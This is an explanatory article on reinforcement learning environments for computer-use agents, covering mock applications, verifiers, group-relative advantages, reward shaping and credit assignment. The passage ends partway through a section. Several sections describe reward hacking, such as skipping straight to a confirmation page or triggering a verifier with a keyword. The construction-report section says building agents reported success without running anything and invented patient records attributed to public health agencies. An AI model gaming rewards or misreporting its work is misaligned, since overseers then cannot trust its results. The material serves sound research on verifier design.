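# Reinforcement learning environments for computer-use agents: construction, rewards, testing and transfer

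## What a training environment for a computer-use agent consists of

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Commercial agents browse the web, fill in forms, manage files and run desktop programs for users. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The agent practises in an *environment*, which consists of a piece of software, its stored data, the actions the agent is allowed to take, and a way to reset everything to its starting state.

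During this training the agent learns from the environment's responses and the scores, so faults in either affect what it learns. If a button in the practice software does nothing, the agent may learn to avoid that kind of button everywhere. If the scoring program accepts sloppy work, the agent learns to do sloppy work.

### Steps, states and tasks

At each step of an attempt, the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot and sometimes also a text listing of the buttons and fields on the page. It replies with an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text, scrolling or pressing Enter. The software carries out the action and the agent receives a new observation. The attempt ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps. One complete attempt, from the starting state to the last action, is called a *rollout*.

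*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) describes a set of imitation web applications built at Microsoft Research. It defines an environment by its possible states, the actions available in a browser, the rule by which the application turns one state into the next, the rule that determines what the agent sees, and the initial state. The state is the contents of the application's database, not the picture on the screen. The trainer can therefore *reset* the environment by restoring a saved copy of the database, and find out what the agent did by comparing the database before and after. Desktop software often has no single database, and *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), a system for turning ordinary programs into environments, defines the starting state more broadly, as the files and running processes inside an operating system.

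A *task* consists of a starting state, an instruction in plain language, and a *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether, or how far, the agent completed the task. Aggarwal and colleagues let the verifier read the whole rollout, while Pandya and colleagues restrict theirs to the outcome, meaning the change in the database or the answer the agent reports.

A task's *horizon* is the number of steps it takes, and it varies widely. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports an average of about 30 steps for OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop work, and 318 tool calls for the successor it introduces.

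### A booking, from start to verdict

Suppose a trainer has built a *mock application*, an imitation of a real product with a database the trainer controls. This one imitates a lodging marketplace, and its database has tables of listings, users and bookings. One listing, Harbour Loft, sleeps four, costs $140 a night and has no bookings for March. The agent is logged in as a user named Dana, who has no trips planned. The site's clock always starts on 1 February.

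The instruction reads: "Book Harbour Loft for three guests from 12 to 15 March." The agent types the name into the search box, opens the listing, opens the calendar, and clicks the 12th and then the 15th. The guest counter starts at one, so the agent presses the plus button twice. It presses "Reserve", picks Dana's saved card, confirms, and declares the task finished, after about a dozen actions in total. The bookings table now has one new row: Harbour Loft, Dana, 12 to 15 March, three guests, $420, confirmed. The verifier compares the two versions of the database, finds a row that matches the instruction, and returns a 1.

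In a second rollout, the agent clicks slightly to the side of the plus button, so the counter stays at one, and the agent carries on. The site shows the same confirmation page, and the agent reports that it has booked the room for three. The new row lists one guest, so the verifier returns a 0. A judge working from the last screenshot and the agent's report could easily have passed this rollout, which would have been a *false positive*. The opposite error, a *false negative*, would occur if the verifier required an empty "message to host" field and rejected a correct booking because the agent had written a note.

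Mock applications used in practice are larger, but the logic is the same. EchoStay, the lodging site that Pandya and colleagues built, has 23 tables, about 3,700 listings taken from a public dataset and 5,400 existing bookings. The successful rollouts they collected there averaged nearly 34 actions. Their verifier uses a language model for the final comparison, because "$288" should count as a match for $287.62. The model is given the instruction, the expected change and the actual change, but not the agent's own account. It accepts extra changes, so Dana's agent would still pass if it also saved the loft to a wish list. The agent would also pass if it booked the right room and then deleted Dana's saved card, because the model checks only for the required change, which is easier than checking that nothing else went wrong.

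The 1 or 0 in this example is an *outcome reward*, given once at the end for the final result. With *partial credit*, the verifier might check four conditions (listing, arrival, departure, guests) and give the one-guest booking 0.75. A *step reward* would be given for an individual action along the way, such as a click shown to have opened the calendar. Each scheme allows different kinds of *reward hacking*, which means getting reward without doing what the task intended. If the verifier checked only whether the browser had reached the confirmation page, an agent could learn to enter that page's address and skip the booking.

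### What the scores are for

The agent samples each action from probabilities that the model computes from the screen, so eight rollouts of the booking task from the same starting database will differ. If three of them end with the right booking, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each success is then 0.625 above the average and each failure 0.375 below it. That difference is the *group-relative advantage*. Training raises the probability of every action in the rollouts above the average and lowers it for every action in those below, in proportion to the difference.

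The reward doesn't show that the guest counter caused the failures. But the three successes make an action common to all eight rollouts, such as clicking the search box, more likely, and the five failures each make it less likely by a smaller amount, so the effects cancel. Two accurate presses of the plus button appear only in the successes, so the model becomes more likely to make them. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called *credit assignment*, and averaging over many rollouts is a crude way to do it. This method fails when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, because every advantage is then zero.

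Imitation is older and simpler than reinforcement learning. A person or a stronger model performs the task, and the model being trained learns to reproduce each recorded action when shown the corresponding screen. It learns from every step, and the environment doesn't need to run during training. Pandya and colleagues began with imitation. They had GPT-5.4 attempt their tasks, kept the 21,009 rollouts that the verifier passed, and trained a much smaller model on them.

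They then argue that there is a limit to what an agent can learn by imitation. A recording without mistakes never shows anyone noticing a mistake and undoing it. In the booking task, a competent teacher does not leave the guest counter at one, so no demonstration shows the agent spotting "1 guest" on the payment page and going back. Adding the teacher's failures would be of limited help, because the student makes different mistakes. The small model misread controls that were in plain view, repeatedly clicked elements that never responded, and stopped early on pages it had not understood. In reinforcement learning, the student practises on its own rollouts, which contain its own errors.

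The argument seems right about recordings filtered for success, but it does not make imitation unnecessary. An agent that never completes a booking gets no reward to learn from, so trainers commonly start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning, as Pandya and colleagues did.

### Why trainers do not simply use the live web

For imitation, someone has to complete each task only once, so a *live site*, a real website in public use, is often enough. The same Microsoft group trained its earlier agents, the Fara models, partly on recordings from live sites. Reinforcement learning needs much more from the software. In the run that Pandya and colleagues report, each update to the model used 16 tasks with eight rollouts each. They measured the result after 50 updates, or 6,400 rollouts of up to 50 actions each. Of the 353 distinct tasks in the pool, 288 required the agent to change stored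 data.

On a real lodging site, the first successful rollout would book Harbour Loft for those dates, making them unavailable to the next one. The group average compares rollouts fairly only if all eight start from the same state, which requires an exact reset. Pandya and colleagues give every rollout its own copy of the database, which also prevents simultaneous rollouts from interfering with one another.

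Public sites also slow down or block automated visitors long before traffic reaches the rate that training needs. Developers who host their own software can run as many copies as their machines can handle. Aggarwal and colleagues ran more than 400 environments at once on 1,600 processors.

Rewards are also harder to assign on a live site. The site's database is hidden, so a second model has to judge from screenshots whether the booking went through. Its typical error is to accept an agent's confident report of an action that never took effect. Some errors of this kind are tolerable on a leaderboard, but training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts. How serious this is depends on how accurate judges can become. Rosset and colleagues (2026), who include two of the *Echoverse* researchers, report that careful design brings a judge's false positives close to zero. A hidden database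 therefore makes trustworthy rewards difficult to obtain, but perhaps not impossible.

Training also needs an environment that doesn't change between rollouts. A date such as "12 March" has to mean the same thing on the thousandth rollout as on the first, but on real websites prices change, dates pass and buttons move. The best evidence for this comes from maintaining a benchmark, not from training. Some OSWorld tasks relied on live websites, and XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, found that CAPTCHAs, blocked connections and site changes weakened its signal over time. For OSWorld 2.0, the lab built its own versions of 31 web services.

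The last requirement is safety. An untrained agent makes mistakes often, and on a live site a mistake can cancel someone's reservation or send their money. In a mock application, mistakes only damage a database that the trainer can discard.

Pandya and colleagues set out these five requirements and conclude that the live web meets none of them. They build mock applications, so they have a reason to stress the contrast, which is smaller for some tasks. An agent that only looks up a recipe changes nothing, so it needs no reset and can do little harm. But the site may still block the agent, its pages may still change, and the reward still has to come from a judge. For tasks that require a login and change an account, the case against live sites looks very strong.

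Instead of building a mock application, trainers can run plenty of real software on their own machines, where it meets all five requirements. Aggarwal and colleagues surveyed about 16,600 applications and judged that roughly 3,400 could run this way, with no online account, paid licence or special hardware. Trainers can also work with the vendor. In October 2026, OpenAI described in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* how it is turning a contract-software company's workflows into training tasks. For other software, trainers build imitations, which lose some realism but give them more control.

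### From small web tasks to whole desktops

Researchers have given learning agents a screen, a mouse and a keyboard since at least 2017, when Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues published the World of Bits platform. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, consists of miniature web pages, each with an automatic reward and one small task, such as pressing the right button or choosing a date. An enlarged version, MiniWoB++, has 125 tasks. They needed little computing power and were easy to reset, but they didn't look much like the software people use at work.

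The next generation of environments was closer to real computer use. WebArena offered working, self-hosted copies of familiar kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum, and AndroidWorld did something similar for phone apps. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents an entire desktop computer, with a setup file for each task and a script to check the result. The designers built these environments mainly to measure agents, although Xie and colleagues also mentioned learning as a use. A resettable environment with an automatic check is most of what reinforcement learning needs, and other groups soon used the same design to produce thousands of practice tasks. However, training on a benchmark's own tasks makes it unreliable as a measure, which is why Pandya and colleagues publicly released only their test tasks.

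Six benchmarks recur in the research on training environments.

| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks on self-hosted websites | Programs that check the answer or the site's state |
| WebVoyager | Tasks on public live sites, mostly finding information | A model that reads screenshots and text |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live sites | A model, or human graders |
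| OSWorld | 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications | A script for each task |
| OSWorld-Verified | The same benchmark with faults repaired, from July 2025 | Repaired scripts, in runs by the maintainers |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long workflows across desktop programs and self-hosted services | Many checkpoints per task, mostly checked by programs |

Scores on OSWorld have risen fast. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks and people completed about 72%. When the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025, the leading single model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 43.9%. By 7 August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the graphical interface, and a system from Intelligence Indeed that can also run code had reached 90.2%. Both scores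 are well above the human figure, but that figure comes from the uncorrected version. Small differences between scores this high mean little, because Epoch AI, a research group, found serious errors in about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, the top score listed on Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* page is 97.7%, as judged by human graders.

Developers now test their newest models on the harder successor, OSWorld 2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results on a subset of OSWorld 2.1 tasks that runs offline: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison does not include the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores are averages of partial credit, which can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent finishes when the tasks are long. In a run on OSWorld 2.0 with modified tasks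 and grading, the preceding model, Fable 5.1, earned 77.9% of the available credit but finished 41.7% of the tasks, according to the tracking site Steel.dev.

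## What the mathematics says about rewards that come only at the end

An agent can do nearly everything right on a long task and still fail, because one uncorrected mistake is enough. Suppose that each step is right with probability 0.99, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that any mistake ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability 0.99^n. For 30 steps, about the OSWorld average, that is 74%. For 300 steps, close to the OSWorld 2.0 average, it is 5%. To reach 74% on the longer task, the agent would have to get each step right with probability 0.999.

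The biggest omission in this calculation is recovery from errors. An agent that enters the wrong date can often see the error and fix it. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the success rate at 300 steps returns to 74% (ignoring the extra steps that repairs take). Assuming that errors are independent also hides differences between tasks. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it now finishes 50% of 300-step tasks instead of 5%. So neither the success rate on long tasks nor the average accuracy per step determines the other. Still, training on outcome rewards depends on successes, which become rare as tasks get longer unless the agent recovers well.

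### The group-relative advantage

Take a group of G rollouts of the same task, with rewards r_1 to r_G and mean reward m. The group-relative advantage of rollout i is

A_i = r_i − m.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training procedure that made this comparison popular, also divides by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, use the divided version to train computer-use agents, with verifier scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

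In a group of eight with a single success, the mean reward is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33, and dividing the advantages by it gives +2.65 and −0.38. In a group with four successes, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 before division and +1 and −1 after it. Division therefore roughly triples the advantages in the first group and doubles them in the second.

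*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division for this reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says the divided formula responds most strongly to tasks where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. That is true of a single rollout but not of the group's total effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the whole group's update scales with s when the trainer divides, and the same algebra gives s² when it doesn't. The even group therefore counts for more either way, at 0.50 against 0.33 for the group with one success with division, and 0.25 against 0.11 without. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, tried both versions and found that leaving out the division helped on harder tasks and made little difference on the rest.

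### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it is also zero, and trainers give such groups no weight. This holds even if one failed rollout reached the payment page while another never found the search box, or if one success took 12 actions and another took 40.

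How often this happens depends on p, the probability that a single rollout of the task succeeds. If rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These outcomes exclude each other, so, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) also derives, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
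|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% | >99% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 59% | 83% | 97% | >99% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | >99% | >99% |

The imaginary agent with 99% accuracy per step would produce a mixed group of eight 91% of the time on 30-step tasks, but only about a third of the time on 300-step tasks. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they take more compute. Sixty-four rollouts take eight times as much compute as eight, and at p = 0.02 they contain 1.28 successes on average, whether they form one group on one task or eight groups on eight tasks.

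The formula applies to each task separately, so an average over tasks can mislead. If half the tasks in a set have a success rate of 2% and half have 98%, the average is 50%, but only 15% of groups of eight are mixed. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of training steps in a run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight, produced groups with identical rewards, and that this share rose during the run. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the hardest problems produced a usable update about twice per run and easy ones about five times. Dividing by the standard deviation gave the hard problems only 17% more weight when they did contribute, so how often a group was mixed mattered more than how the trainer scaled it.

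Trainers can respond by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. They can also give partial credit, so that unfinished attempts get different scores, but this changes what the training rewards.

### One score for every action

Mixed groups have a different problem because every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. In the group with one success, every action in the successful rollout has an advantage of +0.875, including opening the wrong menus and visiting unnecessary pages. A failed rollout may contain 299 good actions and one bad one, and all 300 have an advantage of −0.125.

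This doesn't bias the training, because the pushes on irrelevant actions cancel over enough groups, as they did for the search box in the booking example. But with 300 actions and one success, the trainer has very little to average over, and the update reinforces whatever the agent did on the lucky attempt. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and found the same complaint throughout the field, that a single final result gives the trainer less information as tasks get longer.

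Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out a further problem: the group mean estimates the chance of success from the *start* of the task, but the formula uses it for every later step. Suppose that an agent reaches the payment page and that 90% of attempts succeed from there. Because success is already likely, the last click that completes the booking should get an advantage of only about +0.1, but with the group of eight it gets +0.875. A click that ruins the booking at that point should get about −0.9, but it gets −0.125.

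### Paying for progress without changing the goal

One remedy is to reward progress along the way, but the agent may then collect these rewards and never finish. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles.

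Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says how promising the state looks. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the booking task, let the potential be 0 at the start, 1 with the right listing open, 2 with the right dates chosen and 3 with the right number of guests, and let γ be 1. Opening the listing earns +1 and leaving it costs 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. The potential has to be zero once the task is over, so the last action gives back whatever the agent has collected.

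Over a whole rollout, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. This sum doesn't depend on what the agent did. From any later state s, shaping likewise lowers the expected total reward for every available action by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. This guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also restates the converse, that apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of bonus for individual steps preserves the best action in every environment.

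Milestone bonuses usually lack this form. Suppose that an agent receives 0.2 for each of three milestones, once only, and 1 for finishing. A route that always passes all three milestones but finishes 30% of the time earns 0.9 on average. A route that skips them and finishes 80% of the time earns 0.8. Training would favour the worse route, even though no agent can collect the same bonus twice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about one-time bonuses in general.

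The cancellation can make shaping useless in group-relative training. If the trainer adds up each rollout's shaping rewards (with the same discount) and compares only the totals, all rollouts from the same start receive the same extra amount, and subtracting the mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the procedure scores each action by the rewards that come after it. The potential then serves as a baseline that changes with the agent's state, which the payment-page example lacked. Wiewiora proved a closely related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showing that for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with better guesses about the value of each action.

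The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it quickly or safely. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this in small grid worlds where the agent saw only its surroundings. On a map with lava, a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. The potentials were negative until the episode ended and zero afterwards, so halfway along the path a step into lava earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The total bonuses were still equal, as the theorem requires, but a half-trained agent reacts to the immediate rewards. In 20 runs with a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for retreating, no agent learned the task.

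Office software has no map from which to compute a shortest path, so someone has to guess the potential. The methods in the next two sections avoid this guess by estimating the value of actions from the rollouts.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, compares actions that the agent took from the same state. Rollouts of the same task begin in the same state and often pass through the same later states, such as a page of search results. After the rollouts finish, GiGPO finds these repeated states and groups the actions that the agent took from each one. Each action's score is the final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining. Its *step advantage* is that score minus the average score of the actions taken from the same state, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary group-relative advantage.

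Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. One rollout clicks the second search result, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first result and buys it. Another clicks "Next page" and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step (chosen here for illustration), the first result scores 0.95, the second 0.86 and "Next page" 0. The average is 0.60, so the step advantages are about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The three actions are ranked correctly, but clicking the wrong result still has a positive advantage, because the agent recovered from it and the zero for "Next page" lowered the average.

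The comparison takes about half a second of a six-minute iteration, but it requires states to recur. When none do, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, more than 65% of the state groups contained more than one action. Screenshots are harder to match, because a clock or a half-typed word makes two screens differ, and two screens that look identical may have different databases behind them. A trainer who controls the environment could match the stored state instead, though that misses anything that exists only on the screen, such as an open menu.

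Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) argue in *RELACE* that, with few rollouts, a rare action that precedes a success by chance gets a large advantage. GiGPO compares single decisions instead of whole rollouts, but it has fewer examples of each decision.

### Crediting actions in hindsight

Hindsight methods ask how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. They use the ratio

ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s),

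where π is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took that action given that the rollout later succeeded. Suppose that 30% of attempts succeed from a certain page. On that page the agent presses "Reserve" 40% of the time, and among the attempts that go on to succeed it pressed "Reserve" 80% of the time. The ratio is 2, and the action deserves extra credit. An irrelevant action is equally common in both groups and has a ratio of 1. A harmful one has a ratio below 1.

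Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates h with the agent's own language model. After a success, it adds the final state to the prompt and measures the probability that the model now assigns to each action the agent took. The reward for an action is then ρ times the discounted final reward. Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out that HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score over the rollout instead of computing the denominator for each action. An action that was obvious from the beginning, such as closing a cookie notice, can therefore score highly even though knowing the result doesn't make it more probable. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's own method computes both probabilities, and they describe the resulting weights as relevance, not causal contribution. The same caution applies to HCAPO, because a language model's estimate of which actions fit a good outcome doesn't establish which actions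 caused it.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, success) = π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives

ρ = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

If each action leads to exactly one next state, ρ is the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. In the example, pressing "Reserve" raises the chance from 30% to 60%, which again gives 2. GraphHCA merges the rollouts of a group into a graph with one node for each distinct state, then works backwards from the ends to estimate each state's value. A completed task counts as 1, a failure as 0, and every other state as the discounted average of the values of the states that followed it. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of this value. Good steps in a failed rollout can therefore receive credit if the rollout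 passed through states that successful rollouts also visited.

This credit looks like a shaping reward whose potential is the logarithm of the success estimate, but Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to it. GraphHCA then rescales the credits within each state, so the potentials no longer cancel.

All three methods beat GRPO in their inventors' experiments. Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 24.6 points on ALFWorld. The WebShop gains are uncertain because plain GRPO reaches 75.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, above the 73.8% listed for HCAPO. How well someone ran the baseline apparently matters as much as the method. WebShop and ALFWorld are also unlike a desktop, since they are text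 environments with short tasks and easily matched states.

None of the three helps when every rollout fails, because each derives its credit from the final reward, which is then always zero. Potential-based shaping, partial credit or better initial training by imitation can still provide a signal in that case.

### What a faulty verifier does to learning

The discussion so far assumes correct rewards. Suppose instead that 2% of attempts succeed, and that the verifier accepts every success but also 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 successes and 49 failures, so only 29% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If 50% of attempts succeeded, that share would be 95%. False positives therefore do the most damage when successes are rare, as on hard tasks and early in training. For 90% of rewarded attempts to be real successes at a 2% success rate, the verifier could accept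 no more than about 0.2% of failures.

The false rewards also make uninformative groups look informative. At a 2% success rate, 15% of groups of eight contain at least one real success. With this verifier, 44% of groups have mixed rewards, so about two-thirds of the groups that change the model contain no real success.

It is tempting to conclude that the agent would learn mostly rubbish, but recent theory suggests otherwise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a verifier that errs at random. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends on

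J = (share of successes accepted) − (share of failures accepted).

If J is positive, correct behaviour becomes more common. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the agent worse. The example verifier has J = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The average reward is 0.069, so before any rescaling a real success has an expected advantage of 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 and a failure has 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019. Most of the rewards go to failures, but only because failures are so numerous, and the expected reward for each one is low. Noise of this kind slows learning but does not change the final result. Rad and colleagues found the predicted reversal near J = 0 when they added artificial noise to the rewards for a programming task.

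This result depends on the verifier's errors being random. Suppose instead that the verifier always accepts one kind of failure, in which the agent opens the confirmation page directly without booking anything, and rejects all others. If 4.9% of attempts do this, the verifier still accepts 5% of failures and J still starts at 0.95. But the trick has the same advantage as a real success and is more than twice as common. In Rad and colleagues' model, the correct solution that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If we count the trick as a correct solution, as the verifier does, it crowds out the real successes. As it spreads, the share of failures accepted climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero.

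Experiments with language models broadly agree with this theory. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger can stall learning or make it collapse. In one study, a model trained on mathematics with 40% of questions wrongly scored still reached 72%, compared with 76% with correct scores. In another, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The simple theory doesn't explain one result in the review, in which a different model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped. J is 0.4 in that case, so learning should only have been slower.

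Real verifiers probably make both kinds of error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that models trained on programming tasks with naturally incomplete tests showed no growth in false positives on average, as the theory predicts. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in particular tasks. The average error rate can therefore be acceptable even when the verifiers for a few tasks are badly broken. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where an attempt is a single answer. A computer-use agent has hundreds of steps in which to stumble on a flaw, so I expect learnable false positives to be a bigger problem for these agents.

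### What the formulas take for granted

The mixed-group formula and Rad and colleagues' model both treat each task's success rate as independent of the others. In Rad and colleagues' model, a task that the agent never completes stays at a success rate of zero, because training has no success to reinforce. But one neural network handles all the tasks, so learning to use a date picker in one application may lead to the first success in another. Training on varied software depends on this effect, and neither the formula nor the model predicts how large it is.

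GraphHCA's derivation requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state of the environment. Real software violates the first condition whenever a page loads slowly or a pop-up appears. The second condition fails because an agent's next action also depends on what it remembers from earlier pages, and because an agent with two actions left before the step limit is less likely to succeed than one with fifty.

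The shaping theorem applies to optimal policies, but actual training runs stop long before reaching one. Pandya and colleagues measured their agent after 50 updates. In a run that short, a bonus without the theorem's guarantee might work better than one that has the guarantee but uses a poor potential, and the only way to find out is to run training experiments. The theory of noisy verifiers likewise assumes a known rate at which an agent's attempts hit on a flaw in the grading, and that rate depends on the particular agent, task and verifier.

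## Construction reports: building software an agent can practise on

The calculations above assume that a trainer has software that can start many rollouts from the same state and judge each one. Much of the research on computer-use agents consists of construction reports, papers whose main evidence is a working system of this kind. The researchers describe how they built the system and how large it is, and they usually train a model on it to show that it is useful.

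Some builders install real applications in virtual machines. Others have coding agents write imitations of them. A third group trains a model to predict what the software would display, so no application has to run.

### Installing real applications

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and disk, which a trainer can start, copy and delete. An application installed in one keeps its real menus, dialogs and quirks. The hard part is filling the application with believable data and leaving it on a usable screen. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, this often takes an expert weeks per application. Their system, Gym-Anything, gives this work to coding agents.

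They chose the applications by economic weight. They divided US gross domestic product (GDP) among 894 occupations, roughly in proportion to wages, and then estimated how much of each occupation's output passes through each product:

GDP_software = Σ GDP_occupation × p_computer × s_category × s_software.

The sum runs over occupations. The three factors are the share of the work that involves a computer, the share of that computer work done in one category of software, and the product's share of its category. Suppose accounting produces $100 billion, 80% of the work involves a computer, 30% of that computer work is done in spreadsheets, and Excel has 70% of spreadsheet use. Accounting then contributes $16.8 billion to Excel's total. A language model with web search estimated the last two shares, and Aggarwal and colleagues warn readers not to cite the resulting ranking.

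Many of the highest-ranked products need a paid licence or an account, and the selection procedure replaces these with the closest free alternative. It made about 429 substitutions in producing a list of about 488 products, from which Aggarwal and colleagues built 200. The collection is therefore much more representative of the kinds of work people do than of the products they use.

Three scripts define each environment. The first installs the application, the second loads its data and settings, and the third sets the starting state of one task. A creation agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, researches the application, downloads real data such as public medical scans, writes the scripts, launches the result and takes screenshots. Working alone, such agents often used placeholder data, stopped at a setup wizard, or reported success without running anything. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore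 require the agent to hand its screenshots and logs to a second agent, which audits them against a checklist and returns a list of faults. After each build, the creation agent adds what it learned to shared notes. For example, one agent found that a web platform with several services needs time to start before its interface opens, and later agents waited by default.

In a comparison on ten applications, an auditor running on a different model from the creator found 2.1 more problems per environment than one running on the creator's model, most of them minor or moderate. In the laboratory system OpenELIS, for example, the same-model auditor accepted the patient records as realistic. The other auditor read the script and found that the creator had invented the records and added comments crediting them to public health agencies.

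The finished collection has more than 10,000 tasks on Linux, Windows and Android. Aggarwal and colleagues tested it with imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, training a 2-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 successful rollouts from a much stronger model, Kimi K2.5. The share of test tasks the smaller model completed rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, slightly above the 3.9% completed by a model twice its size without this training. The team checked that every application launches but did not solve every task, so some tasks may be impossible.

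*CUA-Universe* (2026) also uses real desktop software, but lets the agent choose between the graphical interface and typed commands. An agent could rename a hundred files with one command, then look at the folder to check them. The interface and the commands act on the same stored state, so a change made with a command appears on the screen. A 9-billion-parameter model trained in these environments improved strongly on the project's own benchmark and on OSWorld. *CUA-Universe* reports that the skill carried over to a version of OSWorld with tools the model had not seen.

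Real programs can also serve as the reference for grading an agent's work. In *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, the agent explores a running open-source application and then writes its own copy. Hidden tests that the original passes measure how closely the copy matches its behaviour. The applications cover desktop, phone and web, and the set of tasks can grow as more open-source programs become available.

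### Writing imitations with coding agents

Much workplace software runs on the vendor's servers behind a login, so trainers cannot install it. Wang and colleagues built CUA-Gym-Hub, a collection of 94 mock web applications that imitate such products. CUA-Gym combines these with 16 real desktop programs, for a total of 110 environments.

They took categories of work from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and used the Anthropic Economic Index to decide how many applications each category should get. They describe the index as an estimate of software use based on the traffic of AI agents. They dropped categories with less than 1% of the weighted use. These weights favour work that people already give to AI, and could miss software that agents cannot yet operate.

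Three agents build each application. A planning agent reads the real product's documentation, collects screenshots and lists the product's features. It then writes a visual design, a description of the layout and main workflows, a data model, and a prioritized task list. Its instructions rule out logins and real network traffic.

A developer agent turns this plan into a web application. Every application has the same project layout, with the code that stores and reports its state in the same place.

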